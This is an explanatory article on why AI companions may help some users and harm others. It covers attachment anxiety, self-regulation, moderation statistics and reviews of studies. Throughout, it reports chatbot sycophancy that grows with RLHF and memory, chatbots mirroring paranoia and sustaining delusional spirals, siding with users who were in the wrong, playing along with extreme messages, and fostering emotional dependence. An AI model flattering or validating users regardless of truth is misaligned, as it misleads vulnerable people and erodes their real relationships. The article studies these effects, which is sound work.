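# Why the same AI companion can help one user and harm another: attachment style, self-regulation and the evidence

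## What is claimed and how it can be tested

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional closeness. Some researchers studying their effects on loneliness, mood and friendships report relief, while others report dependence and withdrawal. One proposed explanation is that a companion strengthens the habits and moods its user already has, so the same product leaves some people better off and others worse off.

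Suppose Leila and Jonas download the same companion in the same week. Leila has been dreading a talk with her sister about money. She practises it with the companion for three evenings, notices how defensive her first version sounds, and calls her sister on the fourth. Jonas usually calls two old friends on Sundays. Because the companion answers at once, he tells it about his week first, and then has nothing left that he wants to tell his friends. After two months he has stopped calling them.

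The story of Leila and Jonas doesn't establish that the companion helped Leila and harmed Jonas because of something in their characters. Leila might have rung her sister anyway, and Jonas might already have been drifting away from his friends. To test the claim, a researcher has to measure the trait that supposedly sets them apart, preferably before either starts using the companion, and estimate how each would have fared without it.

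For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, all from a Chinese-language online community. They concluded that a companion intensifies the psychological course the user is already on. One woman used hers to work through past experiences and applied what she learned to her relationships with other people. Another said she had become selfish and calculating, and that her partner, friends and therapist had noticed. Whether a companion helps or harms seems to depend on the state users start in, their ability to monitor how the relationship affects the rest of their life, and their contact with other users, according to Pang and colleagues.

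Interviews of this kind are good for finding a hypothesis but weak for testing one. Everyone in the sample was still with their AI partner, so people who had tried a companion and left it are missing. Participants also described how they started and how things turned out in the same interview. Some of them fit into both the helped and the harmed groups. One man whom classmates had bullied at school described his conversations with the AI as healing, but he was also among those who had become less interested in seeing friends and family.

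### Three kinds of chatbot

Some AI products are designed to be companions, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) gives Replika and Character.AI as popular examples. On Character.AI, users create and talk to personas, including fictional characters and public figures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that some companions have tens of millions of active users. They also include results from a survey of 404 regular users, in which enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use companions. Companion users are therefore not just lonely people.

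A therapy chatbot delivers psychological techniques to reduce symptoms, such as those of depression. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist products bring small to moderate improvements in depression. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, handles any task, but some people also use it for company. People sometimes form a bond with an assistant during ordinary work, so it can become a companion without anyone intending it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

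These distinctions limit how far findings about one kind of product apply to another. Lonely people might benefit from a chatbot that leads them through exercises for anxiety but not from one that plays a devoted boyfriend.

### Attachment style

Attachment style is a person's lasting pattern of seeking, trusting and depending on others. The idea comes from John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst who studied the distress of infants separated from their parents. Bowlby argued that children learn from their carers what to expect when they need help. He called these expectations working models and thought people carry them into later relationships. As the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research* explains, people then tend to seek out experiences that fit their expectations and to see others in light of them. An AI companion could therefore amplify the pattern a user already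 has. But Bowlby also accepted that the pattern can change when experience contradicts it, and a companion that always answers might provide that experience for someone who expects to be let down. Attachment theory alone doesn't settle whether a companion will reinforce a user's pattern or change it.

In 1987 the psychologists Hazan and Shaver extended the theory to adult romance. They asked adults which of three paragraphs fitted them best. One described ease with closeness (secure attachment), one discomfort with it, and one the worry that a partner doesn't really love you. About 60% chose the secure paragraph and about 20% chose each of the others, roughly the split that Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth had seen among one-year-olds.

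Most researchers have since replaced the three types with two scales. Attachment anxiety is fear of rejection or abandonment, with a strong need for reassurance. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. A person can score high on both scales, and a low score on both means secure attachment.

Researchers often measure attachment anxiety and avoidance with the ECR-R (Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised), a questionnaire with 18 statements per scale. The anxiety scale includes "I'm afraid that I will lose my partner's love", and the avoidance scale includes "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down". People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the researcher reverses the scores for statements that express security before averaging each scale. In *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*,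 Fraley reports averages of 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance among more than 17,000 people who took the questionnaire online, though he warns against relying on these norms. The two scores correlated at 0.40, so a study that measures only anxiety will also pick up some avoidance.

Fraley strongly advises against sorting research participants into attachment types, because the scores have no natural boundaries and sorting discards information. This loss is worse than usual when studying help and harm, because if a companion switches from helping to harming at a particular level of anxiety, a researcher who has only an "anxious" group and a "secure" group can't find that level.

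### Self-regulation

Self-regulation is the ability to manage one's own behaviour and feelings, and it has two parts. Self-control is the ability to act on a longer-term intention despite a momentary impulse, as when Jonas closes the app at midnight because he has work at eight. Emotion regulation is the ability to influence which feelings one has, how strong they get and how long they last. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Someone might keep strictly to half an hour a day and still have no way of calming down except the chatbot, while someone with an even temper might spend whole evenings on it despite meaning to stop.

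Pang and colleagues use "reflexive self-regulation" to mean noticing how the AI relationship affects the rest of one's life and knowing when to step back. This is narrower than attachment style or general self-regulation. People can only show it once they have such a relationship, so it is hard to treat as a trait they brought to it.

### Three predictions

Three views of chatbots lead to different predictions about the gap between people who start out well (secure, well connected, good at managing themselves) and people who start out badly.

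If a chatbot affects all users by about the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and each user could expect about the average result.

The amplification hypothesis is that chatbot use strengthens existing patterns, so differences between users grow. People who start well would gain more, or lose less, than people who start badly, as in the "rich-get-richer" argument about the early internet.

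According to the compensation hypothesis, using a chatbot supplies what a user lacks, so the worst-off users gain most and the gap between them and other users narrows. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) predicted this for a therapy chatbot and found this pattern in a trial of 977 students (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*).

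Amplification requires a habit to get stronger, and it is easy to confuse with a habit simply carrying over into a new setting. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, describe "attachment-congruent" use of ChatGPT, in which secure students treated it as an extra tool alongside their partners, while avoidant students used it to avoid being vulnerable with theirs. The study had only seven participants, who chose their own attachment label after a short briefing, and none chose the anxious one. Even if the pattern holds up, it shows only that people brought an old habit to ChatGPT.

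### The moderation equation

A moderator is a characteristic on which the size or direction of an effect depends. The standard way to test for one is to fit this equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂M + b₃TM

Y is the outcome, say well-being. T is chatbot use, here 1 for people with a companion and 0 for people without. M is the trait. For someone without a companion the equation reduces to b₀ + b₂M. For someone with one it is b₀ + b₁ + b₂M + b₃M. Subtract the first from the second and what remains is the effect of the companion at trait level M:

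effect = b₁ + b₃M

So b₁ is the effect on a person whose trait score is zero, and b₃ is how much the effect changes with each additional point. The effect is zero where M = −b₁/b₃ and has opposite signs on either side of that value.

This example uses invented numbers for Leila and Jonas. Well-being runs from 0 to 100, and self-regulation (M) runs from 0 to 10. Without a companion, well-being is 40 + 3M. Jonas has a self-regulation score of 2 and Leila has 8, so their well-being scores are 46 and 64, a gap of 18 points. The table shows five things a companion might do.

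| Pattern | b₁ | b₃ | Effect on Jonas (M = 2) | Effect on Leila (M = 8) | Gap with companion | Effect changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | 18 | nowhere |
| Amplification, both gain | 2 | 1.5 | +5 | +14 | 27 | M = −1.3, off the scale |
| Amplification with crossover | −6 | 1.5 | −3 | +6 | 27 | M = 4 |
| Compensation, both gain | 11 | −1 | +9 | +3 | 12 | M = 11, off the scale |
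| Compensation with crossover | 6 | −1 | +4 | −2 | 12 | M = 6 |

The two amplification rows have the same b₃, and in both the gap grows from 18 points to 27. A researcher who tests only whether b₃ differs from zero can't tell them apart, yet Jonas gains five points in one and loses three in the other. A b₃ other than zero is enough to claim that a companion helps some users more than others, but the claim that it helps some and harms others requires a crossover interaction, in which the effect changes sign at a trait level that real users have.

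Compensation can cross over too. In the last row the companion does Jonas good and Leila harm, perhaps because it takes up evenings that she would have spent with friends. The sign of b₃ and the location of the crossing are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one doesn't answer the other. (For a trait such as attachment anxiety, where a high score marks the people who are worse off, the signs of b₃ swap round: amplification makes it negative.)

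The same distinction applies to harm. *CoMPASS* (2026) summarises earlier studies as linking companion use to more loneliness on average, and to growing emotional dependence in a subgroup of users. These findings would fit a crossover, but they would fit equally well if companions were bad for nearly everyone and worse for a few.

Averages can also hide a crossover entirely. In the third row, a group of users whose self-regulation averages 4 would show no average effect, though some gain and others lose. Kraemer (2016) warns in *Messages for Clinicians* that reading a near-zero average as proof that two treatments are equivalent "may be a very serious mistake".

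Widaman, Helm and colleagues (2012), in *Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions*, derive the crossing point with the same algebra and explain how to judge it. The crossing point and its confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) should both lie within the range of trait scores observed in the study. If part of the interval falls outside that range, the data are also compatible with no reversal. These conditions are harder to meet with a narrow sample, because the crossing point may lie at trait scores that none of the participants had.

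Graphs of these interactions can also mislead, because every interaction of this form has two crossing points, one for each variable that could go on the horizontal axis. Widaman and colleagues illustrate their method with 438 children, comparing those with and without a certain gene variant across different qualities of childcare. Predicted social skills rose steeply with better care in one group and hardly at all in the other. The lines crossed near the average quality of care, which changed which group did better, but better care did not lower predicted skills in either group. For companions, the relevant crossing point is the level of the trait at which the effect of use changes from benefit to harm. If the third row of the table is plotted with "no companion" and "companion" on the horizontal axis, Jonas's line goes down but never meets Leila's.

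Moderators are also hard to detect. *Moderators and mediators of intervention effects*, a chapter on evaluating treatments, notes that tests for them need large samples and are usually exploratory, so any moderator found needs replication. A reversal, where a treatment helps one group and harms another, is easier to detect than a difference in the size of a benefit, because effects of +5 and −5 differ by ten points, while +5 and 0 differ by five. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* cites an example in which a study was nearly three times as likely to detect a reversal as a difference in size, when the largest effect in any one group was the same.

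### Traits, steps and states

A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. In *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues use moderators to identify for whom a treatment works differently and mediators to explain how and why it works. Jonas's weak self-control is a moderator if he had it before he downloaded the companion and it shaped how the companion affected him. If the companion led him to drop his Sunday calls and losing them made him lonely, the loss of the calls is a mediator.

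In Kraemer's scheme, a moderator is present before random assignment to treatment or control, and a mediator changes afterwards, partly because of the treatment. This distinction is hard to apply in much research on companions, which surveys people who have been using one for months. Their loneliness may be a trait they brought with them or a state the companion helped to produce.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who used chatbots more intensively. The paper suggests that heavy use may build a habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, or that people with low well-being may both seek companionship from chatbots and use them more. Intensity of use can't serve as M in the equation, because it develops along with the use whose effect is being tested.

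Attachment style may shift, although psychologists treat it as fairly lasting. Pang and colleagues interviewed a woman who had earlier tested as anxiously attached and believed her style had become much healthier since she met her AI partner. If a researcher had measured her only at the interview, she might have counted as a secure person who was doing well with a companion, which looks like amplification. With the earlier score, she counts as an anxious person who improved, which looks like compensation.

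## How chatbot replies can reinforce what a user brings

Most explanations of how a companion could amplify a user's habits and moods describe a loop in which the user's message expresses a mood or belief, the chatbot's reply fits it, and the reply affects what the user writes next.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop could harm people with mental health problems. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and had seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The group expects the greatest risk among people who are already vulnerable, but thinks subtler versions could affect anyone. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

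### The loop, step by step

Suppose Jonas is tired and low when he writes to his AI companion. He says his two old friends never ring him first, so perhaps they don't care about him much. On another day he might have put it more kindly.

The companion runs on a language model, which produces each reply from text that includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and, in many products, notes saved from earlier conversations. All the information in that text about Jonas's friends comes from Jonas.

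Giving a model a summary of a user's past conversations can make it more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without this material, and measured how agreeable the advice was. When the models had a memory profile (a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user), agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1, so memory does not always have this effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so a long conversation may be enough to increase agreement in some models.

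Training also favours agreement. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters tend to like hearing that they are right, so a model can learn to validate people whether or not validation helps them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some kinds of sycophancy can grow stronger after RLHF, though earlier work often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both caused this.

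So the companion tells Jonas that he gives a great deal to these friendships and deserves people who make the same effort. To him, the reply looks like a second opinion in favour of his guess. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs, makes him likely to accept it. He remembers that one of the friends forgot his birthday and types that in too, and the next reply draws on two complaints instead of one.

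The loop can break at any of these points. Jonas might find the flattery silly, or the chatbot might ask whether he has ever told his friends that he'd like them to ring. But he can reject a reply like that. Dohnány and colleagues note that users who dislike how a chatbot behaves can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how such a loop could affect the differences between users. Let s be the strength of a pattern, here a mood, with positive numbers for good moods and negative numbers for bad ones. Each exchange with the chatbot multiplies s by g, which is above 1 if the replies reinforce the mood and below 1 if they counter it.

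Leila starts at +1 and Jonas at −1. At g = 1.1, the loop amplifies their difference. Ten exchanges take them to about +2.6 and −2.6, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 5.2. At g = 0.9, the same loop compensates for their difference, so they end at about +0.35 and −0.35 and the gap shrinks to 0.7.

In both cases, the replies also have opposite effects on Leila and Jonas. Reinforcing replies help her and harm him, and replies that push back do the reverse. But this happens because we assumed that replies only multiply the mood a user brings. Suppose that each reply also adds 0.2 to every user's mood, because the chatbot is cheerful with everyone.

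| g | Lift per exchange | Leila after ten exchanges (from +1) | Jonas after ten exchanges (from −1) | Gap (2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | +2.6 | −2.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | +5.8 | +0.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | +1.65 | +0.95 | 0.7 |

With the lift, both gain at either value of g, but the gaps don't change. Evidence that replies reinforce moods therefore doesn't show that a companion harms people who start out low.

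A constant g is unrealistic over long periods, because moods don't grow without limit and people go to sleep, get bored or hear from a friend.

### Mirroring in conversations

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by simulation. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied the employee's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations of ten turns, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450), after accounting for the paranoia in each speaker's own earlier messages. These results show that two copies of a language model can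 increase the paranoia in each other's messages, but they may not hold for real users, who can check their suspicions with other people.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 exchanges with companions such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each turn for eight emotions. For all eight, the chatbot's reply tended to score higher when the user's turn did. The link was strongest for joy, where replies scored about a third of a point higher for each additional point in the user's turn. For anger, they scored about a tenth of a point higher.

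Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots amplify users' emotions as well as mirroring them, but their test doesn't establish amplification. They took the first message in which a user's emotion spiked and found that the reply scored higher on that emotion than the chatbots' replies usually did. To show amplification, they would need to find that the reply was more emotional than the message it answered, or that the user's next message was more emotional still. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users did, and more joy, more optimism and slightly more sadness. This pattern looks more like the toy model's general lift, at least for angry users.

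Chu and colleagues found that when users turned abusive, chatbots played along with about 60 to 70% of extreme sexual or violent messages and rarely refused.

People who post screenshots probably choose the funny, touching or shocking ones, and half of these conversations had five turns or fewer. The transcripts also don't show how users felt afterwards. Someone who writes something sad and gets a sad reply may feel worse for a week, or may feel understood. Showing lasting change requires measuring how users feel after the conversation, and preferably before it as well.

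*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. However, the researchers had no comparable logs from unharmed users. If those users' chatbots were just as sycophantic, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

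In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs, about 390,000 messages, to estimate who influenced whom. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades with each turn. The effect builds up if new delusional messages arrive before it has faded, and otherwise dies away. The toy model's g plays a similar role.

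A statistical model in which chatbots and users influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. Added up over time, the largest influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages, which took about two and a half turns to halve. A conversation could therefore stay delusional partly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier messages, even if the user's messages had become less delusional.

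Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove causation, since something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, but researchers can test milder effects of a chatbot agreeing with its user.

### Experiments on agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models take the user's side. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

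Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, in a chat of eight turns. At random, people got either a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Their stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot for similar questions was 13% higher. (The "dependence" in the title refers to findings of this sort. The researchers did not measure emotional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot to manage their feelings and are distressed without it.)

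Some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, so that agreement could do harm.

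After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. They spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effects are small, but they concern people's lives outside the chat, which transcripts can't show.

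People who used the sycophantic chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory between conversations. The reinforcing loop may therefore not depend on stored memory.

Users may also choose a chatbot that agrees with them when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels and asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, mostly because people found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them. In the toy model, this would mean that users choose their own value of g.

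### Why users would diverge

These experiments show that agreement affects people on average, but an effect of the same size on everyone would not make them diverge.

Both groups of researchers looked for moderators and found few. Cheng and colleagues report that the effects held across demographic groups and personalities, although sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as objective. In the three-week study, the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and their prior trust in AI advice did not moderate any of the main outcomes. Those tests don't cover the most worrying result, which concerned satisfaction with social interactions, because that was not a main outcome. The findings count against the idea that only vulnerable people are affected, but neither group names attachment style or self-regulation, the traits that matter most for companions,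 among those it tested.

A chatbot's agreement could still affect users differently if they bring different views to it. If one user writes that her sister is impossible and another writes that her sister is probably right, a chatbot that backs them both will give them different replies. This depends on the chatbot agreeing with what the user says, which sycophantic replies don't always do. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. The reply flatters the user by contradicting them, which might help someone who is too hard on themselves.

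Another possibility is that the same reply affects people differently. The communication scholars Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter made this argument about older media in 2013, when they proposed the differential susceptibility to media effects model. In their model, susceptibility depends on disposition (such as temperament and mood), stage of development and social surroundings. These factors influence which media people choose and how strongly the media affect them. Media affect people through what they think and feel while watching, playing or reading. These effects can then change which media people choose later, as well as the factors that made them susceptible.

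Jonas's Sunday fits this model. His low mood is why he opens the app and why a remark about unreciprocated effort affects him strongly, and an evening of such remarks may leave him lower the following Sunday. But Valkenburg and Peter were writing about media such as television, where everyone who watches an episode sees the same content. A chatbot generates different replies for each user, so a trait can affect the replies as well as how the user takes them.

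In the toy model, this means g varies from person to person. If two people both start with a mood of +1, after ten exchanges the one with a g of 1.1 ends up at +2.6 and the one with a g of 0.9 at +0.35.

There is some evidence that chatbots' replies vary with the user's vulnerabilities. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including insecure attachment, in 810 conversations with nine general-purpose chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour, and its scores agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as those ratings agreed with each other.

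Replies to the vulnerable users were more concerning than replies to a healthy comparison user. Scores were highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for insecure attachment than for psychosis or mania. The type of risk differed too. With insecurely attached users it mostly concerned dependence, avoidance and reassurance, whereas with manic or psychotic users it leaned towards harm to others. (Reassurance matters especially to people with high attachment anxiety.)

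Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer version, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least five more exchanges, so a single reply that pushes back can change the course of a conversation. Newer models generally scored better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no concerning behaviour with any type of user.

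The simulated users had instructions to provoke bad replies, so the scores don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. They also cover only the chatbot's replies, so it would take studies of people to find out whether such a conversation leaves an insecurely attached person worse off.

Users with the same traits can also diverge. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive but don't know that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Every user starts out 50% confident in a claim that is true. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot then either passes on a randomly chosen fact or says whatever best supports that opinion, true or not.

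Users very rarely became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds when the chatbot was never sycophantic. When it was always sycophantic, half became that sure of the falsehood and the other half became sure of the truth. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still select facts that suited the user.

All the simulated users had the same starting belief and reasoned in the same way. Their outcomes differed because of chance, including which opinion they happened to voice early on. If real conversations work at all like this, some of the difference between users who do well with a companion and users who do badly will be due to luck, which no measure of attachment or self-regulation could predict.

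## Attachment anxiety and emotional dependence

An AI companion offers reassurance at any hour, and people with high attachment anxiety want a lot of it. Attachment anxiety may therefore distinguish users who come to depend on a chatbot from those who do well. Psychologists had worked out how anxious people seek comfort from each other long before chatbots could provide it.

### Hyperactivation

Mikulincer, Shaver and Pereg (2003), in *Attachment Theory and Affect Regulation*, describe what people do when they feel threatened, whether by an illness or by a partner's silence. The threat makes them want to be near someone who can help. If such a person is available, or if thinking of them is comforting enough, the distress fades and attention returns to other things. If nobody is available, the distress grows, and the next step depends on whether closeness still seems within reach. Someone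 who thinks it is will try harder to get it, by clinging, asking for proof of love and watching for signs of fading interest. Psychologists call this hyperactivation, and it is typical of people with high attachment anxiety. (Someone who has given up on getting help tends to suppress the need for it, which is typical of attachment avoidance.)

Hyperactivation can reinforce itself, because a person who watches closely for rejection finds more signs of it. A bad mood can also make a person doubt their partner, even when the partner didn't cause it. In an experiment by Pereg, people read about either a car accident or a hobby kit, then explained why a partner might have revealed their secret. Among people with high attachment anxiety, those who had read about the accident gave more lasting and wide-ranging causes than those who had read about the hobby kit. Among secure people, the accident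 article had the opposite effect.

Mikulincer and colleagues think people persist with hyperactivation partly because it sometimes works. A partner who often ignores the pleading may occasionally respond warmly, and this partial reinforcement keeps the pleading going. The pattern may begin with parents who respond inconsistently. Mikulincer and Shaver (2016), in *Attachment Processes and Emotion Regulation*, quote the psychologist Cassidy's explanation that a child who relaxes risks losing such a parent's attention, so staying upset makes sense.

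A companion that replies every time breaks with this history, and it might calm anxious users by teaching them to expect help. But if they still doubt that any person will be there for them, each reply may relieve their distress without reducing that doubt, so they need the companion again the next time they are distressed.

### A message after a perceived rejection

Suppose Ines has high attachment anxiety. She texts her boyfriend, Tom, at seven in the evening, and by nine he hasn't replied. She rereads her message for anything that might have annoyed him. At half past nine she tells her AI companion that he is losing interest, and within seconds it replies that she is easy to love and that anyone would be lucky to have her. She feels better, and at eleven Tom writes that he was at the cinema.

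The next time Tom is slow to reply, Ines opens the app after twenty minutes. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which people repeat what has stopped an unpleasant feeling. She also gets less practice at waiting, so she has less chance to learn that the fear would have passed on its own.

The habit would probably grow more slowly with friends, because they are sometimes asleep or at work and most people hesitate to bring them the same worry three times in a week. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that users needn't fear annoying a chatbot with frequent messages. This may matter especially to anxious people, who according to Mikulincer and Shaver sometimes hint at their distress because they are afraid to ask for help directly.

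*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), an account of three years of using ChatGPT for support with panic attacks, warns that an agreeable chatbot that is always available can become a new place to seek reassurance and check repeatedly. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some companion users who had shared their problems and received support increasingly came back for more. But the support didn't always bring relief, and one participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

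Ines's evening could also end well. Mikulincer and colleagues argue that people who feel secure again have more energy for others and can take more risks. Once she has calmed down, Ines might send Tom a friendly message instead of an accusation, or tell him the next day that long silences worry her.

But anxious people seem to have trouble with this step. When secure people are upset, they expect to approach someone, get help, feel relief and go back to what they were doing. Mikulincer and Shaver report that when people wrote stories about pictures of a troubled person, those with higher attachment anxiety tended to leave out the relief and the return to other activities. A companion could help with the missing part by asking Ines what she would like to say to Tom. If it only comforts her, she may spend the rest of the evening in the app.

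There is some evidence that anxious people benefit from feeling secure. *Attachment anxiety benefits from security priming* found that cues of security helped people with high attachment anxiety on a working memory test, and in the therapy chatbot trial by Shoshani and colleagues, less securely attached students gained more. A quick return to the app is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and what Ines does in the hour after she closes it probably matters more.

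### Problematic use and seeing the chatbot as human

In the main surveys on this question, people reported only once how anxious they were and how they used chatbots. Researchers didn't follow them through an evening of use.

Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese adults, most of them young, who had used conversational AI of any kind. Participants rated their attachment anxiety, their emotional attachment to the chatbot and their problematic use, which included trying and failing to cut down. They also rated their anthropomorphic tendency (seeing human qualities in things that aren't human), with statements such as "I think AI is alive". The emotional attachment scale ran from 1 to 7 and the others from 1 to 5.

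Heng and Zhang found a correlation of 0.475 between attachment anxiety and problematic use. After they adjusted for age, gender, education and anthropomorphic tendency, each additional point of attachment anxiety was associated with a 0.260-point increase in problematic use for a user with an average anthropomorphic tendency.

They then split this association into two parts. The indirect part runs through the bond with the chatbot: each point of attachment anxiety went with 0.445 points more emotional attachment, and each point of emotional attachment went with 0.384 points more problematic use. Multiplying these gives 0.171. The remaining 0.089 is the direct part. By this calculation, about two-thirds of the association runs through emotional attachment. (The paper gives 38.7%, which doesn't match its own coefficients.)

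Both parts were larger among people who tend to see AI as human. The table uses Heng and Zhang's coefficients to calculate how much more problematic use goes with one additional point of attachment anxiety. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

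| Anthropomorphic tendency | Through emotional attachment | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The association with attachment anxiety is therefore about four times as strong for users who readily see AI as human as for those who don't. Its direction stays the same across the whole scale, because it would reach zero only at an anthropomorphic tendency of about 0.7, below the scale's minimum of 1.

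The differences between users are modest. Someone whose attachment anxiety is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.2 points higher on problematic use than the average user, who scored 2.1 on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often").

The questionnaires for emotional attachment and problematic use may also overlap, since their scores correlated at 0.80. Attachment may therefore be less a step towards problematic use than another measure of it. Anthropomorphic tendency is also hard to treat as a moderator. Kraemer's scheme requires a moderator to be present before the treatment starts, but Heng and Zhang asked people whether AI is alive when they had already been talking to it. Some may have come to believe it is alive because they had grown attached. Heng and Zhang also suggest that attachment anxiety may increase the tendency to see AI as human, which would make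 this tendency a mediator.

Studies of ChatGPT have found similar links. In *Will users fall in love with ChatGPT?*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2025) surveyed 466 people who had had emotional conversations with the chatbot and found that anxiously attached users were more prone to emotional dependence. Few other researchers have studied this link. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes six studies of psychological and emotional dependence, and only Chen and colleagues' study includes anxious attachment.

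*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 messages from those who shared usable chat histories. Users with higher attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, trusted it more and were more likely to take up its suggestions. They also used more emotional words and referred to themselves more often. A chatbot that responds to such wording would treat anxious users differently even if they never mentioned their relationships. However, the survey's only question about dependence was about relying on ChatGPT too heavily for tasks, rather than for comfort.

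### How much attachment anxiety changes the risk

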